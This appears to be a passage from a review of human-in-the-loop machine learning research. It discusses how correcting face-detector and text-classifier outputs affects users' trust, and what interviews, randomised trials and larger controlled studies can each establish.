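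The two sets of findings can both be right. Even in a blurred photograph, people could usually see the face and judge the box directly, whereas checking the search tool's answer meant watching videos. Order may matter more when outputs are hard to check. That would fit with the effect on agreement, which appeared only for difficult photographs.

The experiments with boxes also provide little evidence about whether participants understood the model. The right answer was always a box around the face, so participants could give it without any idea of how a classifier works. Moving the box onto the face is a sensible way to correct a model, but it doesn't show that the person knows what the model was using.

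### Whether making corrections lowers trust

Correcting a model may change what people think of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review boxes from a simulated face detector. Some corrected the boxes, and others only said whether each output was right. Those who made corrections trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, even when its outputs improved over time. The researchers suspect that correcting an error makes it more memorable. The order of the errors had no significant effect on trust, which agrees with the later experiments by Pesenti and colleagues.

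Only the people making corrections had heard that their feedback would update the detector, so this belief could also have affected their trust. A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), varied the belief separately and found no significant effect. According to the abstract, making corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in the expanded experiment. People who made corrections did rate the detector's change over time more negatively. The follow-up reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it was not an independent repeat.

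In two further experiments with 144 and 94 people, some participants corrected a list of the five words that contributed most to a text classifier's output. Making these corrections had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues argue that people react differently to the text and image tasks because choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, while the position of a face is not. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too, and nobody has varied how subjective the corrections are within a single task.

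Participants in the text experiments also thought the classifier improved from the first round to the last, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the follow-up with images, participants thought the detector got worse, although its accuracy was also constant. A person's impression that their corrections are working is therefore poor evidence that the model is improving.

### What each kind of study can establish

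Interviews are good for discovering what people do, but not for measuring how often they do it. If one engineer in five would fix a model by trial and error, a study of eight engineers has a 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83% chance of including at least one who does this. But even if all eight succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 63%. Interview questions can also change behaviour, because an engineer who has just answered a question about their hypothesis may think more carefully before moving the next slider.

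A trial with a randomised comparison group can isolate the effect of one feature of a tool. Everyone in the trial with bird pictures saw explanations, so the trial measured only the effect of being able to change the patches. In the blackjack study, some groups saw only the recommended move, so the study could measure the effect of seeing concepts.

Larger controlled studies can detect small differences, and their null results are less likely to be due to chance, but they often use simpler tasks. The experiments with 713 people measured the effect of order quite precisely, but only for an invented classifier and a correction that takes six seconds.

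A study of engineers debugging a real model could combine these strengths. All the engineers would use the same sliders, but a randomly chosen half would get the real component descriptions and the rest would get shuffled ones. Each engineer would write down a prediction before the first attempt, and the main measure would be how often that attempt works. If the true success rates were 90% with real descriptions and 70% with shuffled ones, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Interviews with a few people from each group could then help explain it.
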